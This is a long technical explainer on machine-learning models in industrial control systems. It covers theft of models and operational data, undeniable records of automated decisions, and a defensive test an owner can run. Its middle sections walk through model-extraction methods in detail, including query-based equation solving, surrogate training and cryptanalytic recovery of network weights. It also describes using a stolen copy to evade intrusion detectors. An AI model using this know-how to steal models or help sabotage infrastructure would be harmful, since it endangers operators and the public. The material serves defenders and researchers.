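# Machine-learning models in critical infrastructure: preventing model theft, protecting operational data and keeping undeniable records of automated decisions

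## Machine-learning models in infrastructure, and what theft and denial mean

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Engineers choose its architecture (how its calculations are arranged), and training then adjusts its weights (the numbers inside those calculations) until the outputs fit past examples. Electricity companies, transport operators and chemical plants use such models to forecast demand, spot intruders on their networks, and recommend or directly set the controls of physical equipment.

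Besides the risk of inaccuracy, using machine-learning models in infrastructure creates two problems. Someone may steal the model or the data behind it. And when an automated decision turns out badly, the people and companies involved may deny their part in it. For example, the supplier may deny that its model gave that output, and the operator may deny that anyone approved it. Preventing theft mostly requires secrecy, but settling a denial requires showing evidence to an outsider, so the two goals partly conflict.

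### Where the models sit

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office information systems (IT). *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes the usual parts. Sensors take measurements such as temperature, pressure or voltage. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the sensors and sends commands to actuators such as pumps, heaters and switches. If the pressure in a pipeline drops, for instance, the controller speeds up the pumps. Staff monitor and adjust the equipment on screens, and a database called the data historian stores the readings, the commands and the operators' changes.

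Engineers commonly sort these devices and networks with the Purdue model, a set of levels running from the machinery up to head office. The table below follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight other national agencies in December 2025.

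| Level | What is there | Examples of machine-learning use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | None of its own; supplies the data for training |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2 | Supervisory control systems and operator screens for one process | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
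| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Threat detection across OT and IT data; language models for office workflows |

In most of these uses, the model only gives advice. The clearest exception is a model that controls a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because conventional control could not both hold the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. The supplier, Yokogawa (2023), reported that the plant formally adopted the model after a 35-day test in early 2022, and called this the first case of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) directly controlling a plant. The model has been in routine production for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa sponsored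 that article, so its performance figures (a cut of about 40% in steam use, no model-related problems) deserve some caution.

For the first six months, the model only advised. It produced valve settings, and operators who agreed with them typed them into the plant's control system, at Level 2. The engineers then let the same model set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The old alarms and interlocks still worked, and operators could switch the model off. Whether a model advises or acts therefore depends on the connections and permissions around it. The change matters a great deal for records, because operators no longer approved each setting before it took effect.

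Since February 2023, Yokogawa has also sold a similar control service at Level 1 for edge controllers, which are small computers placed next to the equipment. At higher levels, models usually only advise. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for industrial presses, roughly a Level 3 case, that learned from three years of readings (electric current, oil level, pressure, motor speed and temperature) and predicted breakdowns up to a month ahead. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, uses two forecasting tools, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), one for the charge held in batteries and one for large loads that can vary their consumption. Both update hourly and forecast up to a week ahead, and staff use them to identify and analyse problems. On the market side, closer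 to Levels 4 and 5, ERCOT was still developing a model to catch pricing errors, some of which could go undetected under its existing rules for more than six months.

Learned controllers remain uncommon on real power grids. One reason, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), is that standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward and offers no hard guarantee against a catastrophic action during a rare disturbance. The paper adds a separate layer that enforces physical limits whatever the model proposes, much as the ENEOS engineers did with their interlocks.

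### An example distributor, its secrets and its adversaries

Consider an invented electricity distributor serving one region. It is purely illustrative, and it runs three models.

Its load forecaster sits on the business network, where staff, contractors and electricity retailers query it over a network interface. Its intrusion detector sits at Level 3 and receives a summary of recent network traffic once a second, or 86,400 queries a day. It returns a score for each query, and a score above a fixed threshold raises an alarm. Its voltage recommender sits at Level 2 and picks a set-point (the value a controller tries to hold) once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. Changes inside a narrow band take effect automatically, and a control-room operator has to approve anything larger.

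The recommender has a real-world cousin. In January 2024 Northern Powergrid, which runs the network in the northeast of England, Yorkshire and northern Lincolnshire, began using smart-meter data to optimise the voltage for around 15,000 homes and businesses, as reported in Current±'s *Northern Powergrid begins energy efficiency trial*. (The technology need not be machine learning for the parallel to hold.)

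| Model | What is secret | Who is well placed to take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load forecaster | Weights and architecture; customers' past consumption, used for training; live weather and load inputs | A remote user with a query account; an insider with access to the training server |
| Intrusion detector | The alarm threshold; which traffic measurements count; weights; recordings of normal traffic | The supplier that built it; an insider; a state preparing an attack |
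| Voltage recommender | Weights; live voltages and switch positions; the limits of the automatic band; years of historian data | Someone who can open a substation cabinet; the maintenance supplier; a state |

The detector's threshold is only a single number, but it is worth protecting because anyone who learns it knows roughly how much abnormal activity an intruder can cause without setting off the alarm.

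A remote user can steal a model without breaking in, by querying it through a legitimate account. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, defines extraction as querying a model repeatedly to infer its parameters, decision boundaries or sensitive features.

Insiders and suppliers often have copies of the data already. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners, lists questions for finding them. The questions cover whether vendors, service technicians or consultants have a copy, whether there are copies in emails, laptops, backups or the cloud, and whether anyone wipes a controller's logic when it goes out of service. The last question also covers thieves with physical access, who might be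 contractors at a substation or buyers of scrapped equipment. *Principles* notes that adversaries frequently do not need to enter the well-guarded OT network, because the useful data are also kept in less well-guarded places.

There is plenty of recent evidence that states are interested in OT, though it concerns controllers and networks more than models. *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a senior CISA official described groups such as Volt Typhoon, which US agencies link to China, as seeking persistent access to OT systems. In April 2026 CISA warned that Iran-affiliated attackers were interfering with the project files of internet-facing PLCs and manipulating the data on operators' screens, according to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*. An intruder who can reach a controller's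 project file can probably also reach a model on the same device.

AI is narrowing the gap between what states and other attackers can do. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* covers a joint warning from US agencies about unidentified attackers who used AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers. The agencies judged that such scripts greatly reduce the skill and time an attack requires. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* summarises guidance in which the US National Security Agency also warns that adversaries use AI to automate reconnaissance. An operator that plans only for unskilled criminals and well-funded governments will miss a growing group of attackers in between.

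### What the owner loses

The obvious loss from model theft is money. Building a working model takes data collection and cleaning, computing, and a lot of engineers' time. ERCOT found much of its operational data incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and expects models to need continual retuning as the grid changes. At Yokkaichi, the team had to build a simulator of the column before it could start training. A competitor with a stolen copy skips most of this work. For a regulated distributor with no direct competitors, the commercial loss may be small, and it falls mainly on the supplier, which hoped to sell the same model elsewhere.

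For the public, rehearsal matters more, because a good model of the target lets an attacker make mistakes without being noticed. Attacks on industrial systems are hard because each plant is different and mistakes are conspicuous. Cary and Cebul give the example of Havex, a family of malware that gathers information about industrial networks, which was reportedly discovered at one plant in 2014 after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. They also cite malware aimed at a Saudi oil and gas plant in 2017, in which a coding error tripped the safety system and stopped the plant before the attackers could do physical damage. The makers of Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, reportedly tested it beforehand on many of the machines involved in enrichment, which must have been very expensive.

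An intrusion detector is the clearest case. An attacker trying to get past the live detector in the example risks an alarm with every failed disguise. With a stolen copy, the attacker can try a million variations on a laptop, keep one that scores below the threshold, and send it once. Researchers use the term evasion for changing an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help attackers use evasion both to hide attacks and to produce false alarms until operators stop paying attention. They based this projection on past malware and research, not on recorded attacks that used stolen models. Still, the method is simple enough that an operator would be unwise to wait for a public case.

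The model and its data also reveal details of the plant. Engineering data (network diagrams, logic diagrams, equipment addresses) stay useful to an attacker because the equipment stays in place, whereas a stolen password becomes useless once someone changes it. ASD's ACSC gives the example of knowing that address 1250 is a circuit breaker. That fact is unlikely to change in five years and may hold for 20 or more, so an attacker who steals it today has time to write and test malware against it before it goes out of date.

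A long series of process measurements, such as voltages or pressures, shows what an organisation and its customers are doing and how the control system responds, even when the individual readings are too old to help run the grid. Training can preserve that pattern in a model. CISA and its partners warn that measurements used to train or update a model may remain in it "statistically" for longer than anyone meant to keep them. If the example distributor deletes its historian data after two years, a forecasting model trained on those data may still accurately predict the hour at which one large factory starts its furnaces.

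All of this makes the historian an attractive target. It holds, in one place and with timestamps, the data that the distributor uses to train its models and that an attacker could use to train an imitation of the plant. Cary and Cebul's first recommendation is to protect it, but machine learning creates pressure to pool more data and give more people access to them. ERCOT also notes that data not previously considered sensitive may need more security once a model uses them for critical decisions. A saboteur would want the record of which public weather feed the recommender relies on, and how strongly.

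### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Keeping a model secret does not by itself prove what the model did. Security engineers distinguish four properties, and one example message illustrates the differences. Suppose that at 14:07 the example recommender sends a command to raise one substation's set-point from 11.0 to 11.1 kilovolts.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the command. An eavesdropper who copies it off the network breaks only confidentiality, because the right voltage still reaches the right substation. Integrity means that nobody can change the command without authority. Someone who changes 11.1 to 11.6 in transit breaks integrity, even if they could never read the model or its inputs. Authentication means that the receiver can establish who sent the command. Integrity in transit does not establish this, because an intruder's laptop posing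 as the recommender can deliver an intact message.

Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having sent, received, approved or done something. Each of these acts needs its own evidence. Unlike the other three, non-repudiation concerns a later dispute judged by someone who was not there. The substation controller may have had good grounds to accept the command at 14:07. But when a customer sues over damaged equipment in March and the supplier insists that its software never recommended 11.1, those grounds will not help unless the distributor kept evidence of them that an outsider can check.

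Undeniable records usually involve hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns any file, from a one-line command to a model of many gigabytes, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A hash does not hide its input well if there are few possibilities. With only 20 allowed set-points, for example, anyone can hash all 20 and see which one matches. Storing a hash beside a record is also not enough to protect the record, because anyone who alters the record can compute a new hash.

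A digital signature deals with that second weakness. The signer holds a private key, which is a very large secret number, and publishes a mathematically related public key. To sign the 14:07 command, a program computes the command's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches that exact command, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce the signature.

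If the supplier's software and the distributor's controller share a secret key, each command can carry a check value computed from the command and that key. This gives the controller both integrity and authentication, because only the two parties have the key and the controller did not write the command itself. But a judge can't rule out that the distributor, who also had the key, made up the command afterwards with a valid check value, so the distributor needs the supplier's signature to prove who sent it.

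A signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed those particular bytes. It does not show that 11.1 kilovolts was a sensible choice, that the sensor readings behind it were true, or which member of a shift approved the change if they all use one key. After screen tampering of the kind CISA described in April 2026, an operator looking at falsified voltages might sign an approval in good faith and later say, truthfully, "I did not approve that for the grid as it actually was." The record therefore needs to hold what the operator saw as well as the signature.

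### What nine agencies ask of operators

The December 2025 guidance deals directly with machine learning in OT. CISA wrote it with the FBI, the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, and one agency each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

CISA and its partners want operators to know where their training data are, keep those data under their own control, and find out how vendors use them, particularly when that use is overseas or through a cloud service. They advise against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models. They also prefer designs in which the OT network sends selected data out, so that no external model has a standing connection into it. In January 2026, ASD's ACSC (2026) and other partners followed with eight principles for connecting OT securely, covering remote access, third-party support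 and data sharing.

The agencies are more specific about suppliers. They tell operators to negotiate contracts that spell out a product's AI features, to ask for a software bill of materials (a list of the components inside a product), and to learn where the supplier hosts its models. A supplier should tell its customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should set a policy on whether the supplier may train on their data, and should keep control over the conditions for switching AI features on or off. The example distributor should therefore settle the arguments about the recommender before it signs the purchase contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

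The agencies ask operators to log inputs, outputs and timestamps, and to give the AI an identity in the log that is distinct from any ordinary machine or user. Without that identity, a reader of the distributor's log could not tell whether the 14:07 change came from the model or from an operator's account. Their logging advice does not cover signatures or copies kept outside the operator's control. A log without them is adequate for the distributor's own investigation, but a supplier in a dispute can object that the distributor wrote the log and could have edited it.

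The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They want thresholds at which the system falls back to conventional automation or manual operation, and they think large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. Human approval of every change is impractical for the once-a-minute recommender, because nobody can give serious thought to 1,440 approvals a day. An operator who clicks through them creates a record of human approval without much human judgement behind it. The band of automatic changes in the example is one way to avoid this: people review only the larger changes, and a named engineer has to take responsibility for the choice of band.

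The disclaimer states that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary", and existing legal duties continue to apply. The agencies acknowledge that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce even where regulators require one, that international AI standards are mostly written for office systems, and that it is unclear whether current tools for explaining a model's outputs are good enough for OT. Part of the difficulty with audit trails is explaining why the recommender chose 11.1. Proving that it chose 11.1 at 14:07, from particular inputs and with a particular version of its weights, is a separate task, and an operator can make progress on it without waiting for the explanation.

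## Testing how much a model reveals through its answers

Before spending money on defences, the owner of a model should find out how much of it an outsider could reconstruct from its answers alone. The amount depends on what the interface returns and how many queries the outsider can send. It also depends on what counts as a good copy, because thieves want copies for different purposes.

### What counts as a copy

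A retailer that wants to copy the illustrative distributor's load forecaster instead of paying for one needs accuracy, meaning forecasts about as good as the distributor's, even if the two forecasters are wrong on different days. An intruder trying to get past the distributor's intrusion detector needs fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones, because the intruder exploits the original's mistakes. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*.

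High accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. Suppose the detector and its copy each classify 95% of traffic correctly. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on everything, but if their mistakes never overlap, they agree on only 90%.

The most ambitious goal is to recover the model's parameters, which are its weights and a constant for each neuron called the bias. An attacker can never determine these completely, because swapping two neurons in a layer, or doubling everything inside one neuron and halving the weight that the next layer gives it, doesn't change what the network computes. Researchers therefore try to make a copy that gives the same raw output as the original for every possible input. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this functionally equivalent extraction in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*.

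### Stealing a linear forecaster with three queries

Suppose the distributor's forecaster is very simple:

load = 120 + 3T + 0.5P

Here T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, P is the load at the same hour yesterday, and loads are in megawatts. A thief who knows that the formula is linear, but not its numbers, sends three queries.

| T | P | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 300 | 330 |
| 21 | 300 | 333 |
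| 20 | 310 | 335 |

A thief can copy a simple linear model from its answers. Suppose a model forecasts today's load from the temperature and yesterday's load, and returns 330 megawatts for 20 degrees and 300 megawatts. Raising the temperature by one degree adds 3 megawatts to the forecast, so the temperature coefficient is 3. Raising yesterday's load by 10 megawatts adds 5, so the other coefficient is 0.5. Subtracting 3 × 20 and 0.5 × 300 from 330 leaves the constant, 120, which is the last unknown in the model. A linear model with 200 inputs would take 201 queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this kind of equation solving on models that return probabilities.

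Nonlinearity makes the job harder. Suppose the forecaster ignores temperature below 18 degrees, when nobody runs air conditioning, and follows the old formula above that:

load = 174 + 3 × max(0, T − 18) + 0.5P

The three queries above give the same answers as before, so the thief writes down the same formula, which is now wrong by 54 megawatts at 0 degrees. To copy this forecaster, the thief has to discover that it has a bend and where the bend is.

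Rounding can hide the effect of an input. If the interface rounds to the nearest 10 megawatts, the first two answers both become 330, and temperature seems to have no effect. The thief can get around this by comparing temperatures much further apart. With the original straight-line formula and a gap of 40 degrees, rounding changes the difference between two answers by at most 10 megawatts, so the estimated coefficient is off by at most 0.25. The thief can also look for the temperatures at which the rounded answer changes. With P at 300, it changes from 330 to 340 at 21.67 degrees and from 340 to 350 at 25 degrees. An increase of 10 megawatts over 3.33 degrees again gives a coefficient of 3. The thief can find each of these temperatures to within a thousandth of a degree in about 14 queries by repeatedly halving a 10-degree interval.

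Random noise forces the thief to average repeated answers. Suppose the interface adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 6 megawatts to every answer, and the thief wants the temperature coefficient to within about 0.1 megawatts per degree. Comparing two temperatures one degree apart takes about 7,200 queries at each, while comparing two that are 40 degrees apart takes about five at each. But the wider comparison only works if the model is linear between the two temperatures, and a real forecaster probably isn't. Noise and nonlinearity together therefore force the thief to make many more queries than either would alone.

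### Training a surrogate

Solving equations directly gets difficult when a model has thousands of weights in several layers. The usual alternative is to train a surrogate model on the target's answers. The thief first collects inputs like those the target normally receives, which for the forecaster could be old weather records and published demand figures. The thief sends these as queries and trains the surrogate on the inputs and answers, treating the answers as correct. Then the thief finds inputs on which the surrogate is unsure, queries the target with them, and trains the surrogate again. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that this refinement reduces the number of queries, because earlier answers show where the next queries will be most informative.

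How much a model reveals depends heavily on the form of its answers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale with five levels of access. At the lowest level, the user sees only the winning class, called a hard label. The next three levels add the winner's probability, then the probabilities of the top few classes, then those of all classes. At the highest level, the user sees the network's raw output numbers. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened their equation-solving attack, but the attack still did far better than training a copy on hard labels.

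A load forecaster is at the top of this scale because its answer must be a number to be useful, so the distributor can't switch it to hard labels. The detector, however, could report only "alarm" or "no alarm" to most users and show the score to the few who need it.

Attackers who have no realistic inputs to send can use synthetic ones instead. A well-known method is MAZE, which Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi published in 2021. MAZE trains a second network, called a generator, to turn random numbers into inputs on which the surrogate and the target disagree, and trains the surrogate to agree with the target on those inputs. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to produce new inputs on which the two disagree.

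To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the target's answer would change if the input changed slightly, but can't calculate this without the target's weights. MAZE estimates it by sending several nearby inputs and comparing the answers, which uses up queries. It also needs soft labels, because a hard label usually stays the same when the input changes slightly.

DisGUIDE, which Rosenthal and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the estimate by training two surrogates. Its generator looks for inputs on which the surrogates disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong about the target there, which makes the target's answer worth a query. The attacker owns both surrogates and can calculate everything about them without querying the target.

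Attacks of this kind have typically used millions of queries against models that classify small images. At the illustrative detector's rate of one query a second, a million queries would take about 11.5 days. The synthetic inputs may also look nothing like real traffic or weather, so an owner who checks inputs for plausibility could block many of them.

### Finding the bends in a neural network

A trained surrogate only approximates the original model, but for one common family of networks, an attacker can work out the actual weights. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated this as a code-breaking problem, in which an attacker chooses inputs to a secret function and studies the outputs. They pointed out that cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, and that nobody designs neural networks to withstand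 them.

The attack works on networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The term max(0, T − 18) in the forecaster above is one such neuron. The inputs at which a neuron switches on or off form its activation boundary, here the line T = 18. The whole network is linear between activation boundaries, so an attacker can study it with simple subtraction, as in the three-query example.

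When the model returns raw outputs, the attack has four steps, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*.

1. The attacker moves along a straight line through the space of inputs, measuring the slope of the output. Where the slope changes, some neuron has switched. Repeated halving of the interval finds the exact point.
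2. At that point, the attacker measures how much the slope changes in each input direction. In the example it changes by 3 along T and by 0 along P, so this neuron weighs temperature and ignores yesterday's load. For any first-layer neuron, these changes are proportional to its weights. They give the weights up to an unknown multiplier, and researchers call the result the neuron's signature.
3. The attacker works out the sign. The bend at 18 degrees looks the same whether the neuron is on above 18 or on below 18, and a wrong guess would spoil everything calculated from that neuron later.
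4. Once all the signatures and signs in a layer are known, the attacker can calculate that layer's output for any input. The second layer now plays the part of the first, and the attacker repeats the process. The final layer is linear, and ordinary equation solving recovers it.

According to figures in Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, the 2020 experiments took about 3 million queries to extract a network with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters, and about 230,000 to extract a deeper one with 1,110 parameters. The first works out to only about 30 queries per parameter. The attack was weakest at step 3, where the attacker had to try combinations of signs, whose number doubles with every extra neuron.

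Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed that obstacle. Their method finds signs in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each neuron. They recovered the signs of a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons in about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. However, Foerster and colleagues point out that Canales-Martínez's team did not test signature recovery on that network and assumed it would be quick. Foerster and colleagues combined the two steps into one working attack and found that recovering signatures took most of the time. Their networks had at most about 100 neurons, in two hidden layers.

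Rounding outputs can disrupt these attacks, because they all measure tiny differences between outputs, but an attacker can sometimes get around it. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found that rounding outputs to the nearest multiple of 2⁻³¹ (about half a billionth) completely broke the 2020 attack, while changing outputs by only about one part in ten billion. The attack worked again when they spaced its probes further apart, which is also how the thief in the linear example beat rounding.

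### Recovering weights from labels alone

For years researchers described hard labels as a defence against this kind of extraction. A user who sees only "alarm" or "no alarm" can't measure a slope, and so can't see most of the bends. The user can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes.

Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed that the decision boundary is enough in principle. It consists of flat pieces and changes direction wherever it crosses a neuron's activation boundary. An attacker can follow the decision boundary until it turns, record the turning point and the boundary's direction on either side, and repeat this many times. Turning points from the same neuron lie on the same activation boundary, so grouping them correctly reveals the neuron's signature.

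Carlini and colleagues reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a network that classifies small colour pictures, but the attack was less practical than it sounds. In the experiments on trained networks, the researchers used the target's weights to calculate the directions of the boundary and to see when neurons switched, which a real thief could not do. They also skipped the work of grouping the turning points. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimated that grouping 100,000 points for the first layer of that network by the original method would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years. Their method recovered the layer in a little over six hours, although they too used the target's weights to find the turning points.

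The theory also had a gap. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, noticed that some neurons in trained networks are on for practically every input. The forecaster's 0.5P term is a simple case: a neuron that passes on yesterday's load never switches off, because load is never negative, so it never produces a bend. In deep networks, the number of queries needed to find an input that switches such a neuron off can grow exponentially with depth, and ignoring the neuron ruins the recovery of later layers. Ito and colleagues instead recover the neuron's contribution from bends in the next layer, which are easier to find.

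In September 2026 the same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, demonstrated the whole attack on trained networks using labels alone, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They attacked four networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits or clothing, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. They recovered every neuron except those that were off for at least 99% of inputs. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs.

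The new part is the method for finding signs. A neuron's weights help set the direction of the decision boundary on the side of a turning point where the neuron is on, but not on the other side. Over many turning points, the boundary's direction therefore varies more along those weights on the "on" side. The method compares this variation on the two sides to find the sign. It reuses points the attacker has already collected, so it needs no further queries. About 50 points per neuron are usually enough, compared with 100 to 1,000 for the earlier method. On a larger network, with everything else known exactly, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right.

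The 98.5% needs careful reading, because the test inputs were 100,000 sets of random numbers and not pictures of digits or clothes. The figures leave open how often the copies agree on the inputs that the networks were built for. (Recovering the weights as precisely as Ito and colleagues did should make agreement high there too, but that is an inference.)

Even for networks this small, the attack needs an enormous number of queries. Each four-layer network has about 13,500 parameters and took about 5.3 billion queries. The six-layer networks, with only about 500 more parameters, took about 106 billion. At one query a second, the attacks would take 169 years and more than 3,300 years respectively. At a thousand a second, the smaller one would take about two months. The attack needed roughly 390,000 queries per parameter on the four-layer networks, against about 30 for the 2020 attack on raw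 outputs. The networks differ, so the comparison is inexact, but a gap that large suggests that hiding scores makes extraction much harder, though not impossible.

Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and can send it any input. They also assume that the model calculates with high precision and is a fully connected ReLU network, in which every neuron in a layer takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Other papers from 2026 relax some of these assumptions.

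Keeping the architecture secret now looks like the weakest protection for an owner to rely on. Shen and colleagues recover the number and width of the layers, along with the weights, from raw outputs. They guess a layer's width as 1, then 2, and so on, and check for signs that the guess is wrong. If the guess is five too high, for instance, the weights recovered in the next layer end in exactly five zeros. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights to patch after patch of a picture. Each recovered set of weights is zero outside its patch, so the pattern of zeros shows the patch's size. The method recovered the architecture of every network tested, both from raw outputs and from labels.

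Their work also relaxes the assumption that the network is fully connected. So does that of Chen and colleagues (2026), who used about 2.1 billion queries to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from its output labels in under 13 hours.

Low numerical precision is more of an obstacle to these attacks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that they typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, and judges that they do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional models it studies. Many models on field devices use 16 bits or fewer.

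The attacks change inputs in tiny steps along chosen lines, so an interface that accepts only plausible temperatures, to one decimal place, hinders them. They also look for ReLU neurons, which a forecaster made of decision trees doesn't have. For most infrastructure models today, a trained surrogate is probably the more realistic threat.

### Estimating a controller by watching it act

The voltage recommender has no query interface for outsiders. An attacker who can see the network's measurements and the resulting set-points can still collect inputs and answers, but can't choose the inputs.

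Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, gave an early account of this problem for physical systems. They noted that a limited set of observations can't by itself guarantee a copy that is good in every situation, because many different controllers could have behaved identically in the situations observed. Their attacker therefore also needs to know the controller's architecture, roughly how the physical system responds to actions, and roughly which reward the designers trained the controller to maximise.

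In the offline phase, the attacker finds candidate controllers without watching the real one. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller's weights until small changes no longer increase the expected reward, so the finished weights should lie at a peak of the reward, and there may be many peaks. The attacker samples possible weights, estimates how the reward changes around each sample, fits a smooth approximation to those estimates, and uses a constraint solver to list every set of weights where the reward's slope could be zero. Each set is a candidate. If the attacker's knowledge is wrong by no more than a known amount, at least one candidate is guaranteed to be close to the real controller in every situation.

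In the online phase, the attacker watches the real controller. After each observation, the attacker calculates what every remaining candidate would have done and discards those whose action differs from the controller's by more than a set tolerance.

Sajid and colleagues tested this on two standard simulations. For a controller with 11 parameters that swings up and balances a pendulum, the offline phase produced 2,047 candidates. Watching 150 actions then cut these to an average of 4.24 over 25 runs. In one run, the best remaining candidate was never off by more than 0.037, about 1% of the usual range of actions. For a controller that drives a small car out of a valley, 150 observations cut 9,136 candidates to an average of 6.13. In the run they show, the best candidate was off by as much as 0.463, which makes it a fairly crude copy, since actions in the standard version of that task run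 from −1 to 1.

Although the recommender makes 150 decisions in two and a half hours, the method would be hard to apply to it. A grid of samples with ten values for each of 11 parameters already has 100 billion points, and a useful voltage controller would probably have thousands of parameters.

An attacker could instead use imitation learning, which trains a copy directly on observed behaviour. Chen and colleagues (2020) did this without knowing the target's architecture or training method. They first trained a classifier to predict the target's algorithm family from its sequence of actions. Then they trained a copy with an algorithm from that family, alongside a second network trained to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the original's. They reported fidelity of up to 97%. They assumed that the attacker can run the target in its normal environment as often as needed, which is easy with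 a robot that anyone can buy but much harder with a substation.

Stealing the historian would change this calculation because it would give the attacker years of the recommender's decisions at once, but most of those decisions come from ordinary days. In the car experiment, one surviving candidate stayed within tolerance on everything the attacker had observed but exceeded it elsewhere. A copy of the recommender could likewise match the original for months and then behave differently during a storm, when a saboteur would most want to predict the original's decisions.

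### A test the owner can run

An owner can measure much of what a model reveals through its answers by attacking an offline copy. These tests should not be run on the live system, because a flood of strange inputs could trigger alarms or cause more serious harm.

The owner first writes down what a particular attacker can see and send, and how many answers that attacker could collect before someone notices or the account expires. The plan for the illustrative distributor might look like this.

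| | Load forecaster | Intrusion detector | Voltage recommender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker sees | Forecast in megawatts | Alarm or no alarm | Measurements and set-points |
| Attacker chooses | All inputs | Only their own traffic | Nothing |
| Budget | 100,000 queries | 86,400 queries (one day) | 525,600 decisions (one year) |
| Fidelity | Share of forecasts within 1% of the original | Agreement, with alarms counted separately | Share of minutes with the same set-point, with unusual days counted separately |
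| Rehearsed attack | Inputs that cause a badly wrong forecast | Disguised malicious traffic | False readings that push the voltage to the edge of the automatic band |

Next, the owner trains surrogates using only data that the attacker could plausibly have. Giving them the owner's training data would exaggerate the threat from outsiders, although it would fairly test the threat from a supplier or an insider. It also helps to repeat the training with a hundredth and a tenth of the query budget. If fidelity hardly improves between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, a limit of 10,000 will give little protection.

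The owner then measures fidelity on inputs that the surrogate has not seen. A single agreement percentage can mislead. If the detector raises ten alarms in a day of 86,400 queries, a copy that never raises an alarm agrees with it 99.99% of the time. The owner should report agreement separately for alarms and for inputs just above and just below the threshold, since an intruder cares about those inputs.

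The owner also needs a baseline, a surrogate trained on public data without querying the target. If the baseline forecaster comes within 1% of the original 80% of the time and the extracted one does so 85% of the time, an attacker gains very little from querying the interface, because public data is enough to approximate most of the original's forecasts.

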